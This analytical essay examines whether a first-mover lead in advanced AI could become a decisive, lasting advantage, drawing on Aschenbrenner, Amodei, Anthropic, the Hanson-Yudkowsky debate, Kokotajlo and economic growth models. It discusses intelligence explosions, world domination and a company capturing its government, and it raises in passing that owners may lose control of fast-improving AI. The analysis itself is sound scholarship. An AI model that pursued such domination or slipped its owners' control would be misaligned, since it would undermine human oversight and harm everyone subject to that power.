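# Does a first-mover lead in advanced AI become decisive and lasting?

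## The claim and the steps it depends on

A few companies, nearly all American or Chinese, are competing to build artificial intelligence (AI) that matches people at every kind of intellectual work. Researchers call such a system artificial general intelligence (AGI), and they call one that far surpasses the best human minds superintelligence. Some leaders of these companies, and some of the officials who watch them, expect whoever succeeds first to gain an advantage that rivals can never undo.

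A first-mover lead means being ahead of all rivals in AI capability at a given moment, whether or not the lead lasts. The forecast is that at some level of AI the lead becomes decisive and lasting. Much of the forecast's political influence comes from the democratic-lead argument, which is that advanced AI is safer if democracies build it before authoritarian states do. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, restated that view in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He asks the whole field to slow down but still writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

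Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, identify four assumptions behind the case for racing: AGI is feasible soon; whoever controls it while competitors do not gains the power to dominate them; a nation's security and prosperity depend on who holds that power; and somebody else is racing or soon will be. The claim that a first-mover lead becomes decisive and lasting is the second assumption. Without it, the other three still give a country reasons to want good AI, but they no longer describe a race that anyone can lose permanently.

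### What a lead consists of

An AI model is a very large file of numbers called weights. Developers train it by running it on huge quantities of data and practice tasks and adjusting the weights little by little to improve its outputs. Training requires compute, the computing power of specialised chips, and the largest developers have hundreds of thousands of these chips. The same chips then run the finished model for users, so compute limits both how good a model a developer can make and how many copies of it can run at once.

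Anyone with a model's weights and enough chips can run the model without repeating the training, which makes a lead in AI unusually easy to copy. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. Amodei told the newsletter ChinaTalk in February 2025 that the comparison with open-source software doesn't hold, because there is no source code to read, "just a bunch of numbers". Other developers keep the weights private and sell access to the model's answers, but a rival can collect those answers in bulk and train its own model on them. This is called distillation, and it passes on some of the original's abilities without the weights. Diffusion is the broader term for the spread of a technology or its know-how by any route, including published research and staff who change jobs.

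AI that can design better AI could outweigh all of these leaks. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good observed that designing machines is itself intellectual work, so "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines", which could then design better ones again. Good called the result an intelligence explosion, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom made it central to his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The prospect is no longer purely hypothetical. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI.

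When AI progress speeds up, a follower can stay the same time behind the leader and still fall further behind in capability. The time lead is how long the follower needs to reach the leader's current level, and the capability lead is how much better the leader's systems are at a given moment. If capability doubles every *d* months and the follower is *t* months behind, the leader is ahead by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*). A six-month lag gives a factor of about 1.4 if capability doubles every year, and 64 if it doubles every month. Capability has no agreed unit, so these numbers are only illustrative.

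### The forecast at full strength

Bostrom also coined the usual term for the end state, a "decisive strategic advantage". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote its definition as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient" for its holder to achieve "complete world domination". The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that the advantage needed depends on the opposition, so a technology that could have conquered the world of the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also require much more than the power to destroy, perhaps even safety from every present and future attack.

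Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), which summarizes the chapter where the definition appears, separates whether one project will gain such an advantage from whether it will then use the advantage to form what Bostrom calls a singleton, a single global decision-making agency with no rival. Later writers often treat these as one question, but a state could have the means to end all competition and choose not to use them.

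Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the best-known version of the forecast in June 2024 in the book-length *Situational Awareness*. Lawfare reported that he was also raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on the thesis. In the chapter *The free world must prevail*, Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would amount to billions of automated scientists and engineers, who could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compares the resulting advantage to the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with a technological edge of 20 to 30 years destroyed the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000. He concludes that a lead of "a year or two or three" on superintelligence could be just as decisive, even against a rival with nuclear weapons.

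The arithmetic is consistent. If a century of military progress happens in a decade, a lead of two or three years is worth 20 or 30 years of ordinary progress, which is the gap between the coalition and Iraq in the Gulf War. But the chapter also makes a stronger claim, that "a lead of mere months could be decisive". At the same rate, three months are worth two and a half years of ordinary progress, far less than the coalition's lead. The stronger claim therefore also depends on what Aschenbrenner describes as a rapid intelligence explosion, in which only months separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones. The first superintelligences might then be enough by themselves, for instance by shutting down older militaries through hacking, before any factory has produced a new weapon. Aschenbrenner calls this plausible, not certain, and in a footnote describes a limited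 window before someone ahead "will have irreversibly pulled away".

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this the dominance doctrine, one of three broad schools of expert opinion. In the paper's reconstruction, automated AI research makes even a small lead impossible to close, the leader uses that lead to gain overwhelming military superiority, and it then uses that superiority to neutralise its opponents, including by forcibly stopping their AI programmes.

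Amodei makes the claim more cautiously in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, his January 2025 defence of American limits on chip sales to China. In the central passage, which 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO says limiting China's access to AI chips is existentially important* reproduces, he writes that it is unclear whether a world with one leading AI power would last. He then raises "at least the possibility" that a temporary lead could be "parlayed into a durable advantage" because AI can help make smarter AI. This is much weaker than a prediction, but it supports the same policy.

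### A lead without a finish line

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published in May, is the fullest recent case for an American lead made by a company that is itself competing. It starts with compute, where the United States and its allies are far ahead. Chinese developers still stay close at the frontier, which Anthropic attributes to their talent, evasion of export controls and large-scale distillation of American models. If governments stopped the evasion and distillation, it might be possible to "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic expects such a lead to reinforce itself, because more compute allows more experiments, experiments yield better algorithms, and models increasingly do the research.

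In the favourable scenario for 2028, the United States is 12 to 24 months ahead and its lead is growing, so China doesn't match that year's American models until 2029 or 2030. In the other scenario, Chinese models trail by a few months, but the Chinese government spreads them faster through its economy and army, and cheap Chinese systems win much of the world market.

Yet Anthropic also describes the contest as ongoing, and rejects the idea of a race with a finish line "after which one side will conclusively secure victory". It lists four fronts: the intelligence of the models, their adoption at home, their distribution abroad, and a country's political stability through the economic upheaval. A country with less intelligent models could make up for it by adopting AI more quickly and effectively.

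These two lines of thought are in tension. If the lead compounds without limit, the follower eventually reaches a point where it can no longer compete, whatever one calls that point. If it doesn't, "lock in" can only mean holding a position for some years by constant effort. Most of the paper fits the more modest reading. Even in the good scenario, China follows a year or two later, and Anthropic warns that lax policy could forfeit the advantage. In the meantime, the lead provides "breathing room" to set rules, bargaining power with Beijing, and less pressure on companies to skip safety work. Anthropic sells frontier models in competition with the firms it wants to restrict, so it has a commercial stake in the conclusion.

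### Four steps that can fail separately

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) uses the term "Durable Lead Assumption" for the weak step in such reasoning, where advocates cite chip controls and the cost of data centres to argue that a temporary advantage in speed will become a permanent strategic position. That argument does not spell out several steps, because the full forecast requires four things to happen in order.

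1. **Arrival.** One developer, country or bloc reaches advanced AI ahead of the rest by a real margin.
2. **Persistence.** The margin holds or grows.
3. **Conversion.** The leader turns better AI into power over its rivals.
4. **Irreversibility.** No rival can ever recover from that power.

The arrival step depends on what "real" means. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI passing through numbered capability levels. People who favour racing seem to picture some level that dominates every level below it, including the one just beneath. Progress may be smoother than that, in which case a decisive advantage might require being at level 30 while competitors are at 15, rather than leading by a single level. The step also depends on who "one" is. As Grace notes, AI could outproduce all of humanity and still, like most technologies, give nobody a strategic advantage, because different parties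 control different copies of it.

Whether a lead lasts depends on how fast the leader advances and how fast the follower catches up. Theft of the leader's model weights could close a gap overnight, and an intelligence explosion could open one nearly as fast. A follower that stays the same number of months behind may still be falling further behind in capability, so two observers comparing the same countries can disagree about whether the lead is growing.

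Better models give a country power only when they are put to use. Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, told a US Senate subcommittee in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (December 2025) that America could lead at the frontier and still "lose the marathon for durable strategic advantage" if its companies and government were slow to adopt AI. An army has to buy the systems, trust them and build the hardware they direct. Meanwhile, the rival keeps its factories and, in the cases that matter most, its nuclear weapons.

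Rivals that keep developing AI may eventually catch up with even a strong leader. To make its lead irreversible, the leader has to stop them, by threat or by war, and keep them from resuming. Amadori and colleagues add that a state that "wins" may be unable to maintain order at home.

Someone who gives each of the four steps a 70 per cent chance, assuming the earlier steps have happened, should give the whole sequence about a 24 per cent chance (0.7 to the fourth power). The steps are not independent, though. A fast enough intelligence explosion would widen the leader's margin at arrival, let the leader advance faster than rivals could copy it, and speed up weapons research, which is why so much of the disagreement is about whether one will happen.

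### A useful lead and a permanent one

Some of the best-known arguments for leading need only the early steps. Amodei told ChinaTalk that a country two years ahead can spend six months making its own systems safe and still be in front, whereas evenly matched countries dare not pause. Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness similarly argues that a leader could "cash in" part of its lead for safety, and that having a two-year lead rather than a two-month one could be crucial. Both arguments require the lead to last only through the dangerous period.

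A temporary lead can be too short to give developers the time they need to reduce the risks, even if everything said in its favour is correct. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that American companies are "rarely more than 6-12 months ahead of Chinese models", in a passage reposted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Eli Lifland replied for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development (*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, 2026). No present lead is that long, so Lifland's group looks to an agreement with China.

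Whether a lead is permanent matters most to the fear of losing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum model the racing view as a game in which only the order of the payoffs counts. Two countries get 3 each if both hold back and 2 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does, since 4 beats 3 and 2 beats 0. But both would do better if they both held back than if they both raced.

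But the payoffs of 4 for racing alone and 0 for holding back alone assume that the winner's lead lasts. If the lead fades and racing alone brings less than the 3 from both holding back, then holding back is the best response to a rival who holds back. And if a country that holds back alone can catch up and finish with more than the 2 from both racing, it need not race even if its rival does. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) includes this in a formal model as a variable called "Winner's Advantage", which runs from 0, where coming first brings no advantage, to 1, where the winner takes all. At a middling value, the democratic-lead argument can still hold, but as an ordinary case for being ahead, which governments have to weigh against the risks of hurrying.

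### Which evidence bears on which step

The evidence is far better for the early steps than for the late ones. Analysts can measure how far apart two models are this year, but they have to rely on reasoning and analogy to assess an irreversible AI advantage because nobody can observe one before it exists.

| Step | Evidence that bears on it | Main weakness of that evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival | Measured gaps between the best models of rival developers and countries | Tests mostly cover released models, and developers may hold back stronger ones |
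| Persistence | Changes in those gaps over time; cases of distillation, leaks and theft; trends in chips, money and automated research; economic models; the record of past forecasts | Most of the record predates AI that does much of its own research |
| Conversion | Military analysis; the history of technological leads in war and industry | Earlier technologies did not invent further technologies |
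| Irreversibility | Reasoning about lock-in; the fate of past monopolies and dominant powers | No state has ever achieved complete world domination |

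## Arguments from reasoning: why a small lead might grow or shrink

Long before there were rival AI developers to compare, people argued about whether a lead in AI would grow. In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the question in blog posts later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is slang for an AI improving itself so fast that it leaves everyone else behind. Their disagreement, and most of what later writers have added to it, is largely about how much of its progress a leader can keep to itself.

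### Self-improvement as compound interest

Yudkowsky's *Hard Takeoff* (2008) starts with an investment analogy. If a bondholder spends the interest, total returns grow linearly, *y* = *mt*. Reinvesting the interest makes the investment grow in proportion to its current size, d*y*/d*t* = *my*, which gives exponential growth, *y* = e^(*mt*). An AI that does AI research creates a similar feedback loop, because its output raises the intelligence that produces the next output.

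Human researchers get roughly exponential returns from a growing stock of knowledge, even though their brains stay the same. Yudkowsky thought it would be odd if progress followed the same curve once the researchers themselves were improving. He argued that self-improvement should either stall, because improvements stop yielding further improvements, or accelerate rapidly. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A takeoff slow enough for people to follow would need exactly the right law of diminishing returns, a narrow target that Yudkowsky called the "soft takeoff keyhole".

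One reader replied that *m* can take any value, so the equation contains no keyhole and no line between slow and fast. The reader is right about the equation, which also describes a savings account growing at 3 per cent a year. Yudkowsky told a different reader that he could not predict the path, but could still say that the speeds people are able to keep up with are a small part of all possible speeds. But AI development starts inside the human economy, with human researchers and human-built hardware, rather than at a random speed, and the equation doesn't show how quickly it would move beyond that starting point.

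Bostrom argued, in Katja Grace's summary of his chapter, that the leading project gets a decisive strategic advantage if it is far enough ahead of the others, and that a faster takeoff widens the gap. In the historical cases he examined, the leader was typically a few months to a few years ahead. If takeoff lasts only weeks, a leader with that margin finishes before the next project begins its own. Even if the second project starts before the first finishes, an accelerating takeoff could leave it far less capable when the first reaches superintelligence.

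Bostrom also expected an AI project to leak less than a human organisation, since AI might solve the problem of disloyal staff. In a related point, Wu (2022) argues in the student dissertation *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* that a rival who could watch everything the leader did would still lose time switching to the leader's method.

Grace adds an important qualification about the period before Bostrom's "crossover", the point at which an AI's own work starts to contribute more to its improvement than everyone else's work does. In that period, most of the AI's improvement comes from the rest of the world, so the rest of the world is probably improving at a similar rate.

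### Hanson and Christiano: progress comes from many hands

Hanson asked his readers to imagine a venture capitalist considering a business plan from a company called UberTool. The company would use its tools to improve its tools, keep the main improvements secret, and emerge only when its costs were low enough to take over most industries. He asked what would make such a plan believable.

The closest real case Hanson knew was that of Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that computers could become a rapidly improving set of tools for building better tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext to a thousand computer professionals. Few people have had a better head start on a general technology. Yet the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed, and its tools never seem to have made it radically more productive, even at improving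 those tools. Hanson attributed this to good tools needing thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, with the small ones usually accumulating from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's loop was too weak. He cared about "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes one of its own inputs. A mouse makes a programmer somewhat faster, whereas an AI that is better at AI research can immediately start work on its own successor. Hanson replied that he didn't see why AIs should accumulate more advantage than human teams with tools.

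Hanson also listed conditions that make the best competitor much better than the second best, such as unequal resources, wins that make the next win easier, and designs that depend on a few crucial choices. Leaked information, shared standards and the need to buy inputs from one another narrow the gap. He thought farming and industry had produced less dominant winners than the origin of life mainly because information leaked much more easily by then.

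Robin Hanson's view that innovation consists mostly of small steps has some evidence. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he points out that academic progress, measured by how often researchers cite each paper, is not lumpy in any field. He also thought then that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, which is very hard to defend now. His point about small insights doesn't depend on that forecast, but it does require the insights to come from many places. A company running a very large number of AI researchers might produce thousands of small insights on its own.

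Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, quantified the objection in a guest section of Grace's summary. New technologies normally spread, because their owners earn more by selling them widely than by keeping them private. A small group that keeps its technology to itself will do research more slowly than everyone else combined, unless the technology makes up for the difference in size. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world.

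A reader objected that a project would only need to overpower the world's armies or steal what others make. Christiano answered that even a 1,000-fold jump would leave the team smaller than the world's militaries, and that governments would be more likely to confiscate a dominant firm's assets than to let it take theirs. But a larger leader needs a smaller jump. By the same arithmetic, a project that spends $100 billion a year needs only a 100-fold jump, and AI budgets have grown far beyond a billion dollars since Christiano wrote this in 2014.

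He allowed that a company could gain a decisive lead without outproducing anyone. If AI research suddenly went from a small part of what matters in the world to nearly all of it, a company with 0.01 per cent of the world's resources could end up with 90 per cent. He thought this unlikely but worth worrying about. He also agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability could be decisive, and *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he still gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. The two camps therefore disagree partly about how likely a fast takeoff is, rather than whether it could happen.

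### Kokotajlo's argument from gradual progress

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo argued that there was at least a 30 per cent chance that one AI project, or one AI, would become able to dominate the world. Kokotajlo accepted Christiano's slogan that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. Many people had taken this "soft takeoff" to rule out a decisive lead. Kokotajlo later founded the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group Lifland belongs to.

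Kokotajlo claims that on several occasions in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and fighter aircraft facing opponents 30 years older would be limited only by their ammunition. He argues that if a 30-year lead was enough at the pace of the Industrial Revolution, a lead of 3 to 0.3 years should be enough when progress is 10 to 100 times faster, and that technology projects often have leads of that size.

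He then needed to show that a project could hold such a lead even while the rest of the world combined innovated faster. In his model, each project discovers innovations and either publishes or hoards them. Every project can use all the public innovations plus its own hoard. The project with the biggest hoard has the most to work with, so it progresses somewhat faster than any other single project, which adds to its hoard.

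A leader could lose its exclusive knowledge through leaks and spying, or by selling it. Kokotajlo argued that neither would speed up as much as the technology. Leaks and spying depend on people and institutions, which would still move at about their present pace. Even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union needed four more years to build a bomb. The need for income pushes a company to sell what it knows, but investors and parent companies can fund a project at a loss for years, as Google's parent did with the AI laboratory DeepMind, which was then losing roughly a billion dollars a year.

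In Kokotajlo's scenario, the leading companies "go quiet" and the front-runner's lead shrinks from one year to six months. He equates those six months with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution, but this is an arithmetic error, since six months at 10 to 100 times the pace equals 5 to 50 years. At 10 times the pace, the lead falls well short of 30 years.

The 30-year figure is also hard to apply to a company with better AI, because it comes from whole countries that were ahead in nearly everything. Christiano accepted that a major power could pull ahead and easily win a war, over shorter and shorter periods as progress accelerates, but he doubted that smaller groups could do the same. Kokotajlo replied that small groups have often gained control of large ones, and that he imagined a company capturing its government through lobbying and "some skullduggery" rather than by fighting it.

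### The mistake: counting ideas and counting time

*Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (Kokotajlo, 2021) describes a flaw that Kokotajlo considered fatal to his original essay on decisive strategic advantage (DSA). He had measured the lead in hoarded ideas when arguing that it would grow, but in years when arguing that it would be decisive. As far as he could tell, none of his critics had caught this flaw, and he recommended leaving the essay out of a collection of the year's best posts.

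Suppose the follower gains 100 ideas a year, 90 from public research and 10 from its own. A leader with 100 extra ideas that it keeps private is one year ahead. If all progress becomes ten times faster, the follower gains 1,000 ideas a year and could match those 100 in about five weeks. If the leader then finds 110 ideas a year in private and the follower finds 100, the lead grows to only 110 ideas after a year, which is still less than six weeks at the new pace. To stay a full year ahead, the leader would need 1,000 extra ideas.

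The outcome is different if nobody publishes anything. Kokotajlo compares this case to two identical cars accelerating up a ramp onto a highway, one three seconds behind the other. Once both reach 10 metres per second, the gap between them is 30 metres, and at 30 metres per second it is 90 metres, but the follower is still three seconds behind. The same holds for any two projects whose speed depends only on what each already knows, because the follower repeats the leader's history after a fixed delay. Yudkowsky's compound-interest curve is an example, so self-improvement alone doesn't lengthen a time lead.

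Accelerating progress can widen the capability lead even if the lag in time stays the same. If the doubling time of capability falls from a year to four months, a leader six months ahead goes from being 1.4 times as capable as its follower to 2.8 times. This ratio grows only while the doubling time is getting shorter, and stays constant if the doubling time is steady.

Kokotajlo compares public research to a strong wind that pushes both cars equally. If 90 per cent of the lead car's acceleration comes from the wind, its lead grows slightly in distance but shrinks greatly in time. The table compares both cases with the lead Kokotajlo thought sufficient for domination. Its figures are based on a one-year lead at the start and, in the last column, a hoard that stays at about 100 ideas.

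| Pace of progress | Lead needed for domination | Leader's lead if everyone hoards everything | Leader's lead if nearly all progress is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial Revolution | 30 years | 1 year | 1 year |
| 10 times faster | 3 years | 1 year | About 5 weeks |
| 100 times faster | 0.3 years (about 16 weeks) | 1 year | About 4 days |

If everyone keeps their advances private, the leader's one-year lead becomes decisive once progress is more than 30 times faster, but if nearly everything is public, the leader never gets more than about a thirtieth of the lead it needs, however fast progress is. In a comment below the review, Kokotajlo similarly concluded that the more widely a takeoff is distributed, the more an automatic force works against a decisive advantage.

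He still held that the lead needed for domination shrinks as progress speeds up, and that leads of 0.3 to 3 years are common. He also thought that a single company doing 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough to dominate. In the units used here, suppose the leader finds 30 per cent of all new ideas in private, a rival finds 10 per cent, and the rest are public. At 10 times the old pace, the leader pulls ahead by 200 ideas a year and would need more than 14 years to build the equivalent of a 30-year lead. At 100 times the pace, it would need about a year and a half. So his guess is reasonable at the fast end of his range but looks wrong at the slow end.

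### Which kind of lead matters for domination

Under the same review, a reader asked whether the power to dominate should depend on the lead in ideas rather than in time. Kokotajlo conceded that this might be the better model and called his own "a bit janky". His time threshold, which shrinks as ideas come faster, is equivalent to a fixed threshold of 3,000 ideas, since thirty years at 100 ideas a year and three years at 1,000 a year both produce that many. Measuring the lead in ideas therefore doesn't fix the original argument, because a leader with a hoard of 110 ideas is still far short of 3,000.

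In a confrontation, the capability lead determines whether an attack would succeed, because each side fights with what it has at the time. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, makes this point about superintelligence (ASI). The United States would not gain supremacy just by reaching some threshold a week before China, and China is unlikely to lose its power if its AI always stays nearly as good. The time lead determines how long a leader with a crushing advantage has to prepare and use it before the follower reaches the same level. Four days might be enough for a cyberattack but not for building a new kind of weapon.

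Counting ideas also wrongly treats them as interchangeable. One commenter on Kokotajlo's review distinguished a broad advantage across many capabilities from a "tall" one, an overwhelming advantage in a single important capability. New fields tend to yield their easy discoveries in a burst and then slow down, so different actors may be ahead in different things. A total count could hide a tall advantage that matters, or show one actor leading even though the follower has the one capability that would deter an attack.

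### Why catching up may be easier than leading

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give reasons to doubt that a follower has to work as hard as the leader did for each step, an assumption made even in the case where everyone hoards. Following the researchers Brundage and Werner, they point to diminishing returns: each further gain in capability takes more additional computing power and data than the last. If every step takes ten times as much compute as the one before, a leader with ten times the follower's compute is only one step ahead. The follower can also distil the leader's models, an option the leader didn't have. At present levels of security, a determined state could steal the leader's model weights. Observers generally put AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five would stop the best-resourced state attackers.

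This explains well why followers stay close, but it doesn't show that they can catch up completely, because a follower who learns by copying has nothing left to copy at the frontier. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also identify the main way the argument could fail, which is that better algorithms might escape the diminishing returns that affect compute and data, with each generation of AI finding still more efficient methods for the next. Growth models like Tom Davidson's are designed to address questions such as whether these gains run out.

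Their other reply to the intelligence explosion argument is that an explosion may not leave any country in charge. A decisive strategic advantage requires an actor who controls the leading AI, and a very fast, less cautious takeoff makes it more likely that nobody does, which would also be bad for the follower.

Because of these doubts, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, the same as when both countries hold back. They had already cut the payoff when both race from 2 to 1 because of the dangers of haste, and they conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. On their numbers, though, racing still never does worse than holding back. The two options tie if the rival holds back, and racing brings 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. Their case for holding back therefore depends on their further argument that restraint makes the rival less likely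 to race.

### When AIs hold the secrets

In 2025 Kokotajlo made a stronger version of his earlier claim about leaks. Technology ordinarily spreads at a human pace, as engineers elsewhere take apart a company's product and work out how to make their own. If one country's AIs are advancing technology at 100 times the normal rate, a copy that takes even a month or two to make may be obsolete by the time it is ready. Leaks and spying should also fall sharply, because almost no humans would know the important secrets. Nobody can place a human spy in a research organisation made up of AIs, and Kokotajlo expects that its owners could stop the AIs from leaking and defend them against less advanced hackers.

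One objection is that followers will also have AIs and can use them to copy faster. Kokotajlo accepts this when the two sides' AIs are about equally good. But his argument concerns a leader some months further into an intelligence explosion, where the follower's AIs speed up its copying by much less than 100 times.

Beyond leaks, this reply depends on how much of the field's progress the leader produces. In the model behind Kokotajlo's retraction, faster general progress shrinks a time lead when the leader produces only a small share of that progress. If a developer's own AIs come to do most of the useful research and their results stay inside the company, this effect weakens, and the case in which the leader hoards its advances becomes the realistic one. AI already does a growing share of research at the leading developers.

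The claim about secrecy is weaker. An AI company's secrets include its model weights, which a thief can copy without understanding them. A Soviet spy in 1945 could bring home drawings, but someone who steals the weights of an AI that does research needs only enough chips to run it. The people who run and guard the data centres and give the AIs their orders would also remain possible sources of leaks, even if none of them could follow the research. And the expectation that AIs won't leak assumes that their owners control them, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt in a fast takeoff.

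The reply also applies only after the intelligence explosion has begun. Until then, people hold the secrets and often leak them, so the leader's margin when the explosion starts depends on how well it has kept its secrets.

Even if the leader kept its work perfectly secret, the follower would make the same discoveries itself a few months later, and if progress levelled off, it would reach the same plateau after the same delay. Kokotajlo grants that trailing countries could catch up, or nearly, if the intelligence explosion stalled and many years of gradual industrial growth followed. But he expects the explosion and the industrial growth to overlap, so that by the time the follower's AIs are nearly as good as the leader's, the leader will already own more than half of the world's productive capacity and be able to cut the follower off.

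## Economic models and simulations

Kokotajlo expects that a leader in AI could come to own most of the world's productive capacity. Whether this is possible depends on economic growth as well as AI research, because most of the world's factories, mines and workers are outside any one country. Several researchers have used mathematical models to study whether a head start in AI could lead to economic dominance on that scale.

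### Growth that speeds up with size

Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could change economic growth, examines the simplest version of the question in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025). He asks whether the country that leads in AI could come to produce nearly all of the world's output without attacking anyone. He calls the essay speculative and its conclusions tentative.

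Economies have recently grown roughly exponentially. If the American economy is eight times the size of the British one and both grow at 3 per cent a year, it will still be eight times the size a century later. AGI could change this by letting a country spend one year's output on chips and robots that do the work of people, and this extra labour would produce more output to spend the next year. Larger economies would then have higher growth rates than smaller ones. Davidson notes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth very much.

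If a country's growth rate is proportional to its output, then d*Y*/d*t* = *kY*², and output at time *t* is *Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*), where *Y*₀ is starting output and *k* sets how strongly output affects the growth rate. The table shows output for two countries that start at 2 and 1, with *k* = 0.01 and no trade or copying between them.

| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Ratio | Leader's growth rate | Follower's growth rate |
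|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2% | 1% |
| 25 | 4 | 1.33 | 3 | 4% | 1.3% |
| 40 | 10 | 1.67 | 6 | 10% | 1.7% |
| 49 | 100 | 1.96 | 51 | 100% | 2% |

The formula gives the leader infinite output in year 50, so it can describe real growth only for a limited period, and the size of the final advantage depends heavily on when the acceleration stops. The follower stays a fixed time behind the leader, as in Kokotajlo's case where everyone hoards. The follower reaches an output of 2, the leader's starting level, in year 50.

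Davidson accepts that such a lead could be temporary. A country with 90 per cent of world output would eventually reach the limits of technology, and the others would then catch up. He suggests that the leader could make its advantage permanent by claiming resources in space while it is ahead. Those resources are far larger than the Earth's, which receives less than a billionth of the sun's energy. Even if countries divided the solar system in proportion to their economies, the leader would hold 90 per cent of its resources, and the others couldn't reduce that share by later copying the leader's technology. He leaves open whether a country with 60 per cent of world output could take more than 60 per cent of space.

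### Trade and the need for half of world output

Countries that trade with each other grow more as a single large economy would. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If every country had access to the same AI and the rest of the world traded freely, the United States would face a bloc three times its size, and the equation that predicts faster growth for the larger economy would predict it for the bloc. Davidson concludes that a country or alliance can outgrow everyone else only if it starts with more than half of world output.

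He thinks a country leading in AI could plausibly come to produce more than half of world output. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a comparable rise would take the United States to about 70 per cent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half. However, the route through US growth alone assumes much of the result, because the country must grow from a quarter of the world economy to more than half before the equation gives it an advantage.

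No country makes everything it needs. If the United States cut itself off from trade, it would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about making chip-printing machines. Davidson imagines that a sudden break in trade might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. A country with more than half of world output would still have more than half afterwards, and if its economy doubled every year, it would soon make up the loss. It could also use the threat of a break to negotiate better terms, or withdraw from trade gradually.

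An alliance may also be unstable. Suppose 100 people each control an equal part of the economy, and 51 of them form a bloc that outgrows the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this may prefer a rule that nobody outgrows anybody else. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold such a bloc together, and a single country has a government that can keep half of its economy from breaking away.

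### Copying, the objection Davidson finds strongest

A follower can copy technology that the leader had to discover, which is how several poorer countries caught up quickly in the twentieth century. To stop falling further behind, the follower in the table above needs copying to add only one percentage point to its annual growth at the start, but more than eight by year 40 and 98 by year 49. Copying therefore works best early, before the leader's growth has accelerated, and a follower that copies enough in those years never needs the much larger increases.

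Davidson expects a lot of copying by default because of where the world's factories are. AI would supply plenty of thinking, but making things would still take workers, machines and raw materials. For example, American AI systems would instruct workers in German factories, and those factories would build the first generations of advanced robots. If several American companies competed to sell this service, the German firms might keep most of the profit. To prevent this, the American government would have to block sales that make both its companies and its economy richer.

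Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. He finds it most likely that the United States and its allies would make that effort against authoritarian countries by extending today's export controls on chips. A small group that had seized power in a coup might also do so. He is unsure whether either could limit copying enough.

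A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* agreed with Davidson that other countries would eventually catch up if left alone, but expected the leader to use its few months of superiority to sabotage them. If the leader has to sabotage its rivals to stay ahead, economic feedback alone isn't enough to keep it there.

Davidson also considers whether one company could outgrow the rest of the world. Copying matters less in this case because a company can more easily refuse to sell. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of productive capital. A company that acquired $1 trillion of robots and factories and doubled them every month would have $512 trillion after nine months. Davidson first estimated that such capital would take about a year to double just after AGI arrives, so he thought rivals would probably catch up before the company could outgrow the world. He revised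 this view in the discussion because the company would have much better AI than the first AGI by the time its rivals caught up, but he would still bet against the company succeeding.

### RAND's model of a decisive economic advantage

Davidson discusses copying at length, but his equation has no term for it. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), which Tobias Sytsma wrote for the American research organisation RAND, presents a more detailed model that includes one. Sytsma uses it to examine when economic feedback outweighs copying. He defines a decisive economic advantage as a lead that keeps widening through this feedback until the follower can no longer restore the balance. It can arise without a decisive strategic advantage, and he does not claim that it would be permanent or let the leader coerce anyone.

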